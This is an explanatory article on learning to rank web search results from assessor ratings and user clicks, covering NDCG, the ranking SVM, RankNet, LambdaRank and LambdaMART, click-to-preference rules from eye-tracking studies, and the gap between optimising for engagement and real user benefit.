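# Ranking search results from user satisfaction signals: pairwise learning and the risks of optimising for engagement

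## What a search ranking is and how it is judged

A web search engine takes the words a user types, called the query, and returns a list of web pages with the most promising ones first. The order matters a great deal because most attention goes to the top result, attention falls quickly below it, and few users look past the six or seven results that fit on a desktop screen, according to a review of eye-movement and click studies in *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* by Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025). Google sets most of these rankings in the United States. It handled nearly 90% of the country's search queries in 2020, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) in the government's antitrust case against the company.

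Search engines once ranked results mainly with formulas that counted matching words. Large engines now also rank with machine learning, an approach called learning to rank. Engineers train a model, called a ranking function, on examples of better and worse results. The model scores each result for a query, and the engine shows the results in order of score. Many of the training examples come from records of what earlier users did.

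### From the query to the results page

Suppose a user types "do I need antibiotics for a sinus infection". Before the query arrives, a program called a crawler has copied a large part of the web, and the engine has built an index of which words occur on which pages. The first stage of ranking uses this index to find candidate pages. According to the trade publication Search Engine Land, Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of Search, testified at the 2023 antitrust trial that Google uses its main signals to score tens of thousands of documents at this stage and keeps the top few hundred.

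For each candidate page, the engine computes features, which are numbers that describe the query, the page or the fit between them. The oldest features measure word matching. A page scores higher if the query's words occur often in it, and a rare word such as "sinus" counts for more than a common one such as "need". Other features record how many pages link to the page, how old it is, and the user's language and location. *A Brief Tutorial on Supervised Learning to Rank* (Hager and de Rijke, 2023) lists more than 136 features for Microsoft's Bing and more than 700 for Yahoo. Nayak put the number of Google's signals at "maybe over a hundred".

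The ranking function turns these numbers into one score per page. A U.S. Department of Justice court exhibit, which records an interview with a Google engineer, mentions an internal table showing ten results, each with its score under every top-level signal and a total. Models that need more computation run last, on few pages. In a cross-examination printed by Search Engine Land, Nayak agreed that RankBrain, one of Google's machine-learning components, adjusts the scores of only the top 20 or 30 documents, partly because of how much computation it needs. The engine then sorts the pages by total score and displays them. In Search Engine Land's *Google's Jeff Dean*, Google's chief AI scientist described AI Search as the same narrowing and ranking, followed by a model that writes the answer, so a page that ranks too low cannot contribute to the answer.

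The search engine logs what the user does next. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* mentions which links users click and how long they hover over a link. Google also records abandoned queries and the time before a first click. The court found that Google keeps 18 months of a user's search history by default and uses the data to improve its results. The current ranking therefore affects the behaviour that engineers will use to fit later rankings.

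### Where the examples come from

A ranking function needs labels, statements about which results are good for which queries. Engines get them by asking people and by watching people.

The people they ask are paid assessors, who read a query and a page and rate how well the page answers the query. Each rating is called a relevance judgment. Google uses more than 10,000 external assessors around the world, who work from public guidelines of about 170 pages. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* reports 719,326 quality tests with assessors in 2023, and 124,942 experiments in which assessors compared two sets of results side by side.

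Judgments of this kind are slow and expensive to collect, especially good ones. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) published rare figures from inside Bing in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*. They tested each group of labellers against "gold" labels, which came from people who had made the search themselves and knew what they wanted. The figures below are relative to Bing's ordinary crowd workers.

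| Labeller | Accuracy | Time to get labels | Throughput | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | hours to days | 1/100 | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | hours to days | 1/15 | 5 times |
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | hours | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 with a tuned prompt | +28% | minutes to hours | 10 times | 1/20 |

Because of the result in the last row, Bing has used language models, alongside expert human labellers, for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. These are the company's own numbers, and Thomas and colleagues note that they depend on its contracts and training. Cheaper models have done worse. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models grade passages from 0 to 3 on two standard test collections. The models gave a higher grade than the human assessor in 45 to 67% of cases and a lower one in 5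 to 12%. The same models were better at choosing between two passages, provided their choice was consistent. Swapping the order of the passages changed the choice in 24 to 45% of pairs, but when the choice stayed the same, it matched the human order 85 to 93% of the time.

Human judgments are not a fixed standard either. In one experiment that Thomas and colleagues cite, assessors who saw a document for the second time gave it the same label only 52% of the time. Collecting more labels averages out random errors like these, but it doesn't correct a misunderstanding that assessors share. If assessors don't realise that people who type a company's name usually want its home page, ten times as many labels from them will contain the same error.

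The alternative is to take the labels from the log of users' clicks. Clicks cost almost nothing to collect, since users produce them anyway, and they arrive by the billion and within seconds. They also cover cases that assessors cannot. Google (2008) wrote that it received many millions of queries every day that it had never seen before and would never see again, far more than any panel could rate. Hager and de Rijke add that assessors cannot label personalised results, and cannot ethically label private material. They also note that expert labels stay fixed while relevance changes over time, whereas the log shows within a day that users have stopped clicking on an outdated page.

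Clicks are a weak signal of quality because users don't mean them as judgments. In internal slides that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) released, Google staff considered a user who clicks on three results and concluded that all three are probably bad, because three clicks suggest a hard query. Clicks also suffer from position bias, meaning users click more on higher results, whatever their quality, because they see them more often.

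Search engines therefore use both human ratings and search logs. The same slides describe learning from logs as "the main mechanism behind ranking". PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy* summarises testimony that one of Google's models, RankEmbed, draws on 70 days of search logs and scores from human raters. Google's public account is that ratings "do not directly impact ranking". Few readers would infer from this that ratings help train a ranking model, but the account is compatible with the testimony if a rating never moves the page that was rated and only helps to fit the model that scores every page.

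### Scoring a ranking

Engineers can use relevance judgments to test a new ranking function before any user sees it. They run it on a fixed set of queries and compare its orderings with the assessors' grades. The usual measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which Järvelin and Kekäläinen introduced in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*. It assumes that a highly relevant document is worth more than a marginally relevant one, and that any document is worth less the further down the ranking it appears, because the user is less likely to reach it.

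In the form now common, the result at position i has a grade yᵢ, and the discounted cumulative gain (DCG) of the list is

DCG = sum over i of (2^yᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG is this sum divided by the DCG of the best possible order of the same results. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the engine returns three pages for the sinus query, in this order. The first is a long forum thread in which sufferers trade remedies and alarming stories. The second is an online pharmacy's page, which promises that antibiotics will bring quick relief and includes an order form. The third is a health-service page that says most such infections clear up without antibiotics and gives a short list of warning signs that call for a doctor. An assessor grades the pages 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

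| Position | Page | Grade | Gain (2^grade − 1) | Divisor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forum thread | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Online pharmacy | 2 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.89 |
| 3 | Health service | 3 | 7 | 2.00 | 3.50 |

The contributions add up to 6.39. The ideal order puts the health-service page first and the forum last, which gives 7.00 + 1.89 + 0.50 = 9.39, so the NDCG of the displayed list is 6.39 / 9.39, or 0.68. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original version uses the grade itself as the gain and, with a base-2 logarithm, starts the discount one position later. The same list scores 0.87 on that version. NDCG figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same convention.

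NDCG measures agreement with the assessors, so it is only as reliable as their grades. Relevance is a contested idea, and Coghlan and colleagues observe that in practice it usually means "aboutness", whether the document is on the topic of the query. The pharmacy page is clearly on topic, so an assessor with no medical training and only a minute to judge it could well have given it a 3.

Methods for fitting the ranking function differ in what they treat as one training example. A pointwise method predicts the grade of each result by itself. A pairwise method learns from preference pairs, each recording that result A is better than result B for the same query, and penalises the model when it scores B above A. A listwise method uses the whole list of results for a query and trains the model to improve a measure such as NDCG.

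Hager and de Rijke use a small example to show that predicting grades well is different from ranking well. One result is relevant (label 1) and four are not (label 0). A model that scores the relevant result 0.6 and the others 0.5 has a total squared error of 1.16 and a perfect ranking. A second model scores the relevant result 0.1 and the others 0.2. Its error is lower, at 0.97, but it ranks the relevant result last, for an NDCG of 0.39. *Unbiased LambdaMART* (2018) argues that pairwise and listwise methods usually have an advantage because the order of documents matters more in search than their absolute relevance.

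Pairs are also practical, because people find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to place either on a scale. Bing's gold labels are pairs that engineers create from real searchers' tags of good, neutral or bad. There were about 2.5 million of these pairs at the time of the study by Thomas and colleagues. Clicks can be turned into pairs too, since a click is weak evidence of how good a page is in absolute terms but may indicate that the user preferred it to a page just above.

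### Engagement, satisfaction and benefit

A satisfaction signal is any recorded behaviour or answer that engineers take as a sign that a result helped the user, such as a click, a long visit or a survey reply. The term can blur the differences between engagement, reported satisfaction and user benefit. Engagement is the amount of interaction a system gets from its users, such as clicks, time and return visits, regardless of its value to them. Reported satisfaction is what users answer when asked whether a result helped. User benefit is what a person gains from a result, judged on reflection and with the facts known.

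For many queries, the distinction between engagement, satisfaction and benefit doesn't matter in practice. Someone who looks up a pharmacy's opening hours clicks once, is satisfied, and has the information they need. For the sinus query, though, the forum thread may well score highest on engagement, since a worried reader can spend half an hour there and return the next day for replies. The pharmacy page may score highest on reported satisfaction, because a user hoping for a quick cure would find one on offer and tick "yes, this helped". The health-service page takes a minute to read and its advice to wait is disappointing, but if that advice is right, the page does the user the most good.

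Search engines have reasons to treat the three as one. Google tests a new feature on a small share of users, usually 0.1% at first, and compares their clicks, queries and abandoned searches with those of a control group. It says it uses these figures to check that engagement is positive, which it takes as assurance that results have become more relevant and useful. It ran 16,871 such live experiments in 2023. The inference is often sound, and little other evidence is available at that scale. Clicks are logged immediately and surveys reach some users, but the log never records whether the person with the sinus infection took a useless course of antibiotics over the following week.

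People also disagree about how much of this is a search engine's responsibility. Coghlan and colleagues compare several roles an engine might play to human occupations. A "Customer Servant" returns what matches the query as written, without guessing what would be good for the user. A "Librarian" uses context and past searches to try to work out what the person is really looking for. For a Customer Servant, a pharmacy page that answers the question as typed is a proper result. The Librarian role makes it easier to justify returning the health-service page, but a Librarian that infers people's aims from their past clicks is again relying on behaviour as evidence.

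Both kinds of engine therefore need a proxy, a measurable quantity to optimise in place of the real goal. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Clicks and visits may track benefit well enough while engineers only observe them, but less well once engineers train a model with hundreds of features to increase them. A ranking fitted to behaviour may then produce more clicks and visits without providing more benefit.

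## Learning from pairs: RankNet, LambdaRank and LambdaMART

An assessor who compares two pages only has to say which one answers the query better, without deciding what separates a grade of 2 from a 3 and keeping to that standard across thousands of unrelated queries. In *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008), trained assessors took about 40% less time to compare two pages than to grade one. Clarke and Vtyurina (2020) add, from earlier studies, that assessors are more consistent when they compare pages, and that their comparisons agree better with the preferences inferred from users' clicks.

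The case for comparisons is even stronger with clicks, because they are poor evidence of absolute quality. Joachims, in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), gives an example from LASER, a search engine for Carnegie Mellon University's computer science pages. Its developers tried three ranking functions that people judged to differ substantially in quality. Over about 1,400 queries, the average position of a click was nearly the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users had apparently clicked on the most promising results they saw, however good or bad those were.

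A ranking function has no need of an absolute scale either, since adding 10 to every score leaves the order of the results unchanged.

### The ranking SVM

Joachims built the ranking SVM on this idea. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes of examples with the widest possible gap between them. In the simplest version for ranking, a page's score is a weighted sum of its features. Each preference pair constrains the weights by requiring the preferred page to score at least 1 more than the other.

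Suppose the engine has only two features, word matching and incoming links. The health-service page on sinus infections has the values 0.6 and 0.9, and the forum thread has 0.8 and 0.2. If users prefer the health-service page, the weights w₁ and w₂ must satisfy

(0.6 − 0.8) w₁ + (0.9 − 0.2) w₂ ≥ 1

The two pages' features appear in the constraint only as differences, so an ordinary classification SVM can learn the ranking from one difference vector per pair.

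Real preferences conflict, so usually no set of weights satisfies every constraint, and finding the weights that satisfy the most is computationally intractable for large problems. Joachims instead gives each pair a slack, the amount by which it falls short of the required gap, and minimises

½ |w|² + C × (sum of all slacks)

Without the first term, the model could reach a gap of 1 by scaling up all its weights. Keeping the weights small widens the margin, which is the distance between the closest pairs in feature space. The constant C controls the trade-off between a wide margin and fewer wrongly ordered pairs. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't also the global one.

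Joachims tested the method on Striver, a meta-search engine he wrote. It sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, AltaVista and HotBot, pooled the top 100 links from each, and ranked the pool. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it from the end of October 2001. By 20 November they had produced 260 queries with at least one click. Joachims extracted pairs by treating a clicked result as preferred to the unclicked ones above it, and trained the ranking SVM on these pairs.

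For the next two weeks, Striver merged the learned ranking with a competing one into a single list. Users saw nearly the same number of top results from each ranking, however far down they read, and nothing marked which ranking a link came from. The table gives the number of queries on which users clicked more links from one ranking than from the other.

| Rival ranking | More clicks on learned ranking | More clicks on rival | Equal or no clicks |
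|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 46 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| Simple merger of the five engines | 21 | 9 | 22 |

All three differences are statistically significant at the 95% level, but the result is narrow. The learned function used Google's ranking as one of its inputs, and a place in Google's top ten had the second-largest weight of any feature. Striver was adapting the results of Google and its competitors to one small group with similar interests, so it favoured links from CiteSeer, an index of scientific papers. The evaluation also used clicks, the same kind of behaviour that had supplied the training pairs.

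### RankNet and the probability of a preference

The ranking SVM treats a pair as right or wrong by some amount. Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, replaced this with a probability. Their method, RankNet, uses a neural network to turn a page's features into a score. If d is the score of page A minus the score of page B, the model's probability that A beats B is the logistic function of d:

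P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a growing lead for A moves it towards 1. The training penalty is the cross-entropy between this probability and a target t, which is 1 if A is the preferred page and 0 if B is:

Loss = −t ln P − (1 − t) ln(1 − P)

When A is preferred, the second term is zero and the loss is −ln P, or ln(1 + e^(−d)). If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference d is 0.5, the probability P is 0.622, and the loss is 0.474.

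To reduce the loss, training needs its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as a score changes. For a pair in which A is preferred, the gradient has the size 1 − P, which is 0.378 in this example. It pushes A's score up and B's score down by equal amounts. The model cannot move the scores directly, so it changes its weights a little in whatever direction has that effect, and then goes on to the next pair or query. The push depends on how wrong the current scores are:

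| Score of A minus score of B | Probability that A wins | Loss if A is preferred | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| −3.0 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to the scores is close to zero when the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, and its size approaches but never exceeds 1 when the order is badly wrong. Burges and colleagues expected this limit to make the method more robust to mislabelled pairs than a squared error would be.

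Microsoft researchers tested RankNet on 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, with 569 features per page and human ratings as labels. The training pages yielded about 3.5 million pairs. Over the first 15 results, a one-layer RankNet reached an NDCG of 0.477 and a two-layer RankNet reached 0.488, against 0.460 for RankProp, a neural network that trains on one page at a time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.01, so the gain over RankProp is modest. Faster training gave Microsoft a practical reason to adopt RankNet as well. According to Microsoft's later retrospective, *RankNet*, the company's previous system needed several days and a cluster of computers to train a ranker, while RankNet took a couple of hours on one machine.

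### What the scores converge to

Users often disagree about a pair. Suppose the training data hold 100 comparisons between the pharmacy page and the health-service page, and 60 of them favour the pharmacy. If d is the pharmacy's lead in score, the total loss is

60 ln(1 + e^(−d)) + 40 ln(1 + e^d)

Each of the 60 pairs pushes d up with a force of 1 − P, and each of the 40 pushes it down with a force of P. The forces balance when 60(1 − P) = 40P, which gives P = 0.6. The score difference d is then the logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.405, and more training on the same data will not change it.

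The model therefore reproduces the frequency of the recorded preference. The loss is the same whether the 60 users found the pharmacy page more helpful or the engine displayed it above the other page. The model matches the frequency exactly only if it can set the score difference for this pair independently of other pairs. A real ranking function shares its weights across millions of pairs, so it may only approximate the frequency for each one.

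Ignoring the margin term, the ranking SVM's total penalty for the same disagreement is lowest when the pharmacy leads by exactly 1, whether the count is 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Its scores therefore show which result the majority preferred but not how large the majority was. RankNet has trouble with unanimous pairs, because the logarithm of 100/0 is infinite and the scores can keep drifting apart for as long as training continues. One remedy is to stop training when NDCG on a separate set of queries no longer improves.

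RankNet's formula is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for paired-comparison experiments. Each item has a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each item's strength is e raised to the power of its score, this probability is the logistic function of A's score minus B's.

The model assumes that a single number can represent each item and that this number is the same for everyone comparing the items. It also assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on their two numbers, not on the other results on the page or the order of display. The usual way of fitting the model treats the comparisons as independent, although one user may supply several.

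Under these assumptions, the probabilities for some pairs determine those for others. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A must beat C about 69% of the time. Burges and colleagues prove that the probabilities for neighbouring items in any ordering determine all the others. They nevertheless considered the Bradley–Terry assumption too restrictive for their purposes, because no set of strengths can make A certain to beat B and B certain to beat C. RankNet's scores are also finite, so it can approach such certainty but not reach it.

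### LambdaRank and the top of the list

RankNet gives every pair the same importance, wherever the two pages stand. A search engine's users mostly look at the top. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, illustrates the conflict with a list in which the number of wrongly ordered pairs falls from 13 to 11 while the ranking gets worse. Fifteen results, two of them relevant, are enough to reproduce his figures:

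| | Positions of the two relevant pages | Wrongly ordered pairs | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 and 15 | 13 | 0.77 |
| After | 4 and 10 | 11 | 0.44 |

The second list has fewer misordered pairs, but a user who reads only the first three results no longer sees the one relevant page that was among them.

Training on NDCG directly would avoid this, but NDCG has no usable gradient because it depends on the scores only through the order they produce. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the order and NDCG unchanged, but when two pages swap places, NDCG jumps. Training uses only the gradients of the loss, not its value, so Burges, Ragno and Le, in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (2006), wrote down the gradients they wanted without first finding a loss to derive them from. They tried ten rules for these gradients on web search data, and the one that worked best is the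 core of LambdaRank.

The model first sorts the results by their current scores. For each pair it then calculates how much NDCG would change if the two pages swapped places and all the others stayed where they were. It multiplies the RankNet gradient by the size of that change. With d as the better page's lead in score, the result is

λ = |ΔNDCG| / (1 + e^d)

In each pair, the better page gets an upward push of size λ and the worse page an equal downward push. A page's total push is the sum of the pushes from all its pairs.

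Each of the two relevant pages in the list of fifteen forms 13 pairs with irrelevant ones, and RankNet treats all these pairs as equally important. But swapping the relevant page at position 1 with an irrelevant page changes NDCG by 0.40 on average, compared with 0.06 for the relevant page at position 15. LambdaRank therefore gives about six times as much weight to keeping the top page in place as to moving the bottom one up.

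Burges, Ragno and Le compared RankNet and LambdaRank on 10,000 test queries from a commercial search engine. LambdaRank had the higher NDCG, and its simple linear version did about as well as a two-layer RankNet when they counted more of the list. On a company intranet with only 400 queries, LambdaRank again had the higher average, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also sped up training by adding up all the pushes on a page before updating the network, instead of making a slow update for every pair. This made RankNet itself train 5 to 8 times faster on web data.

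For years nobody knew exactly what LambdaRank was minimising. Burges describes an empirical check in which the trained weights are nudged in many random directions to see whether NDCG rises. If it falls in all of 459 directions, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would improve it. Hager and de Rijke cite a later proof, published by Wang and colleagues in 2018, that LambdaRank optimises a lower bound on NDCG.

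### LambdaMART

LambdaMART keeps LambdaRank's gradients and replaces the neural network with boosted regression trees. A regression tree sorts pages into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether the word-matching score exceeds 0.7, and gives every page in a group the same number. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. MART, short for multiple additive regression trees, is a standard way to do this. Burges sets out the procedure:

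1. Give every page a starting score, either zero or the score from an existing model.
2. Sort each query's pages by score and calculate the total push λ on every page.
3. Fit a small tree that predicts these pushes from the pages' features.
4. Set the value of each group from the pushes in it and from how quickly they would weaken as the scores changed.
5. Add a fraction of the tree's output to the scores, and return to step 2.

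Each tree uses the pages of all queries at once, so a new tree may make the results worse for some queries as long as the total improves.

In 2010 a Microsoft team won the web search track of Yahoo!'s learning-to-rank challenge, for which 1,055 teams had registered, with a combination of LambdaMART models. The win wasn't due to the pairwise gradient alone. Microsoft reports that before LambdaMART existed, boosted trees that predicted which of five grades a page belonged to had already beaten LambdaRank's neural network. Its researchers attributed this to trees being better suited to their data. Burges concluded that fast training, which allows more experiments and larger data sets, mattered more than the choice of algorithm, provided the model was flexible enough.

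### Pairwise losses in 2025 and 2026

*A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (2025) repeats the standard objection that pairwise losses do not directly optimise measures such as NDCG. For this reason it classes LambdaRank as listwise, though many other accounts call it pairwise. Both labels are defensible, since the gradient is a sum over pairs and each pair's weight depends on the whole list. The method remains in use. The default ranking objective in XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, is based on LambdaMART, according to the documentation for version 3.0.0.

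The main alternative is a listwise loss, which turns all the scores for a query into shares that add up to 1. Each page's share is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over every page in the list. Training compares these shares with target shares derived from the labels. For two pages scoring 1.0 and 0.5, the first page's share is 0.622, the same as RankNet's probability, so the two approaches differ only on lists of more than two pages.

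Recent systems often use a listwise loss. *MagicSelector* (2026), which ranks software tools for AI agents, first trains its model to judge each tool separately, then trains it further with a listwise loss. *CARPO* (2025), which ranks ways of executing a database query, uses a listwise loss partly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. RankNet's loss is still being adapted for new kinds of model. *From Noise to Order* (2026) develops a ranker based on diffusion, a technique that learns to reconstruct data from noise, and defines a version of RankNet's loss for it.

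Direct comparisons of pairwise and listwise losses show no clear winner. In *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026), neural networks scored patients for donor hearts. The pairwise loss gave a 0.2% better outcome with 4 features, and the listwise loss was better by less than 0.1% with 34. The suggested explanation is that many pairwise comparisons stabilise a model that has little information, while a model with more information can make use of the whole list. Such small differences in organ allocation are weak evidence about web search. *Metric-agnostic Learning-to-Rank via Boosting and Rank Approximation* (2026) tested a listwise method for boosted trees against simpler variants of itself, and the full method did better in 5 of 8 comparisons.

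RankNet's loss works with any model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, including a language model that gives each page a score. Language models can also supply the pairs, and in Yu and colleagues' tests, small models were better suited to this than to grading.

### Cycles, crowded queries and noise

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each user's preferences are consistent. For example, three equally large groups of users might enter the sinus query. The first group prefers the forum, then the pharmacy, then the health service. The second prefers the pharmacy, then the health service, then the forum. The third prefers the health service, then the forum, then the pharmacy. Two thirds of users would then prefer the forum to the pharmacy, two thirds the pharmacy to the health service, and two thirds the health service to the forum.

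RankNet can train on such pairs, as Burges points out, but it cannot represent them, because a single score per page always produces a consistent order. The loss for this circle is lowest when all three scores are equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, and the order on the screen is arbitrary. If the engine has features that distinguish the groups, such as location or search history, it can learn a separate order for each group.

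Queries with many results can also dominate training. Ten results with distinct grades form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If training adds up the loss over all pairs, the longer list counts 110 times as much as the shorter one, although each may represent one user with one question. Dividing each query's loss by its number of pairs corrects this, but gives a single doubtful pair in a short list more influence. LambdaRank's use of NDCG, which has a maximum of 1 for every query, reduces the imbalance but does not remove it.

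The effect of noisy pairs depends largely on whether the errors are random. Suppose 80% of users prefer A to B, and a logging fault reverses one pair in ten at random. The recorded share preferring A falls to 74% and the best-fitting score difference falls from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still ranks first. Errors that consistently favour B can reverse the order, and adding more pairs with the same bias only increases the model's confidence in the wrong ranking.

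Even clean pairs don't record how good the pages are. Hager and de Rijke warn that pairwise scores are "notoriously uncalibrated", which is a problem when another system, such as an advertising auction, needs to use a score as a probability. So in search, a page can win every comparison for its query and still be a poor answer if the pages it beat were worse.

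## Turning clicks, dwell time and surveys into preferences

RankNet and the ranking SVM learn from preference pairs, but a search log records the query, the results in the order the engine displayed them, and what the user did next. Engineers need a rule that turns these records into pairs, and every such rule depends on an assumption about how people read a results page.

### Clicks

Joachims recorded clicks by routing each link through his own server, which logged the query and the link and then forwarded the user to the page. For each query, he stored the words, the ranking and the set of clicked links.

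In his example, a user searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on results 1, 3 and 7. If the user read from the top, they saw result 2 and decided not to open it before clicking on result 3, and they passed over results 2, 4, 5 and 6 before clicking on result 7. His rule for Striver, that a clicked result beats the unclicked results above it, therefore gives five pairs: 3 beats 2, and 7 beats 2, 4, 5 and 6. It gives no pairs among the three clicked results, and none for results 8 to 10, which the user may never have seen. Result 1 wins no pairs because no result is above it.

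Every pair the rule can produce, including these five, favours a lower result over a higher one. In *Are Click-through Data Adequate for Learning Web Search Rankings?*, Dou, Song and colleagues (2008) repeat an objection from earlier work that a model could satisfy all such pairs by reversing the ranking. This makes the pairs hard to use when the existing ranking is reasonable.

### What the eye-tracking studies found

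Joachims's rule assumes that people read results from top to bottom and skip a result because it looks worse than the one they click. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tested these assumptions by recording where people looked, in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007). The article extends a 2005 conference paper.

In the first of two studies, 34 Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. Eye tracking gave usable data for 29 students. The researchers counted a result as viewed if the student's gaze rested on its summary, meaning the title, address and few lines of text on the results page.

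The students did mostly read from the top. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second in 83% of cases and the first in 74%, but at the fourth in only 48%. The assumption is weaker further down the page, since they had looked at the second result in only 55% of cases before clicking on the sixth. Part of the shortfall is probably measurement error, because the tracker missed the clicked result itself in 18% of those cases, but "7 beats 2" is still a less secure inference than "3 beats 2".

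For the second study, the researchers recruited 22 more students, 16 of whom gave usable eye data, and altered Google's results for some of them. One group saw the normal ranking, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all ten results in reverse order. None of the students suspected anything. Reversing the page moved the average click from position 2.66 to 4.03, so the students did respond to the quality of the results. But they also clicked on worse results. When human judges ranked the summaries on each page from best to worst, the results students clicked had an average rank of 2.10 on normal pages and 2.45 on reversed ones.

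Position also affected which of the top two results students clicked, although they looked at both about equally often. The table counts the queries on which a student clicked exactly one of the two.

| Order on the page | Summary the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
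| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

When the judges preferred the second summary, the students still chose the first 15 times and the second 9 times. Joachims and colleagues suggest that students trusted Google to put the best result first. The counts are small, but in both conditions the students were significantly less likely to click on the better result when it came second.

The researchers then compared several rules for extracting pairs. Judges ordered the web pages from the second study by relevance, without seeing Google's order. The table applies each rule to clicks on results 1, 3 and 7, in that order. Its last column gives the share of each rule's pairs that matched the judges' order, leaving out ties.

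| Rule | Pairs from clicks on 1, 3 and 7 | Average pairs per query | Agreement with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A click beats every skipped result above it | 3>2, 7>2, 7>4, 7>5, 7>6 | 1.37 | 78.2% |
| The same, using only the last click | 7>2, 7>4, 7>5, 7>6 | 1.18 | 80.9% |
| A click beats a skipped result directly above it | 3>2, 7>6 | 0.37 | 80.7% |
| A click beats an unclicked result directly below it | 1>2, 3>4, 7>8 | 0.68 | 67.4% |
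| A later click beats an earlier one | 3>1, 7>1, 7>3 | 0.20 | 64.3% |

Two judges agreed 86.4% of the time, so Joachims's original rule comes fairly close to the level of agreement expected from a second judge. Its agreement with judgments of the summaries didn't change significantly when the researchers swapped or reversed the results. The rule is robust to position because it produces a pair only when the user skips a higher result and clicks a lower one.

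The rule that prefers a clicked result to the one directly below it has the opposite weakness. It always confirms the displayed order, so it looks accurate whenever that order is good. In the first study it agreed with the judges 84.1% of the time, but it would have agreed 62.4% of the time even if users had clicked the first result for every query without reading anything.

Users decide which results to click by reading summaries, which can be misleading. For most of the rules, agreement with the judges was about 3 percentage points lower when the judges read the pages themselves. In the sinus example, the pharmacy's page might win pairs because its title promises quick relief, even if people who read all three pages would prefer the health service's.

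The participants were young, well educated and experienced with search engines, and they were answering set questions. None of them were trying to manipulate the ranking with fake clicks, as some people do on the open web.

### Query chains

A rule that uses one query at a time can compare only the results the user saw for that query, so no click can promote the right page if it is missing from the list. Radlinski and Joachims (2005) addressed this in *Query Chains* by linking the successive queries a person makes when looking for the same thing.

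One user of the Cornell University library's search engine typed "NDLF", looking for the website of the National Digital Library Foundation. The engine returned only meeting notes that mentioned people who worked there, probably because the site did not contain the abbreviation. If such a user rewords the query and clicks on a page, that page would probably have been a better answer to the first query than the results the engine returned. From this preference, the engine can learn to return pages that don't contain the words the user typed, and to correct errors such as "Lexis Nexus" for the database Lexis Nexis.

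The accuracy of these pairs depends on whether the user clicked on a result of the earlier query. If they did, the page they clicked on later counts as better than the results they skipped earlier, and the judges agreed with 68.0% of these pairs. If they clicked on nothing, the later page counts as better than the top two results of the earlier query, on the assumption that the user read and rejected both. The judges agreed with 84.5% of those pairs, close to the 86.4% agreement between two judges. When Radlinski and Joachims applied the top-two rule to earlier queries that did receive a click, agreement fell to 67.7%. A query without a click, followed by another query with one, is therefore strong evidence against the first set of results.

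Joachims and colleagues suggest that memory explains why the rule is weaker, since earlier results are no longer on the screen when the user clicks a later one. On reversed pages, the rule agreed with judgments of the summaries only 54.6% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

An engine also has to identify which queries belong together. On the library site, a model could do this accurately from the words and results two queries shared and the time between them, but it was unclear whether this would work as well on the web. In a test on the library's live search engine, the ranking trained on query chains beat both the original ranking and one trained without chains.

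### Adding up everyone's clicks

Dou and colleagues used a simpler method that doesn't need any single click to be reliable. They added up 46 days of clicks for 12,000 queries from a commercial search engine. For each query, they treated a result with more clicks as preferred to one with fewer. The resulting preferences can confirm the displayed order as well as contradict it.

They compared these pairs with expert ratings using Kendall's tau-b, which subtracts disagreements from agreements, adjusts for ties, and runs from −1 to 1. For pairs in which users had clicked on both results, tau-b was about 0.20 on the training queries. Without ties, that would mean 60% of pairs agreed with the experts. It rose to 0.35 when the researchers included pairs with one unclicked result, because most unclicked results had lower ratings. It reached about 0.7 when they kept only pairs that differed by more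 than 500 clicks.

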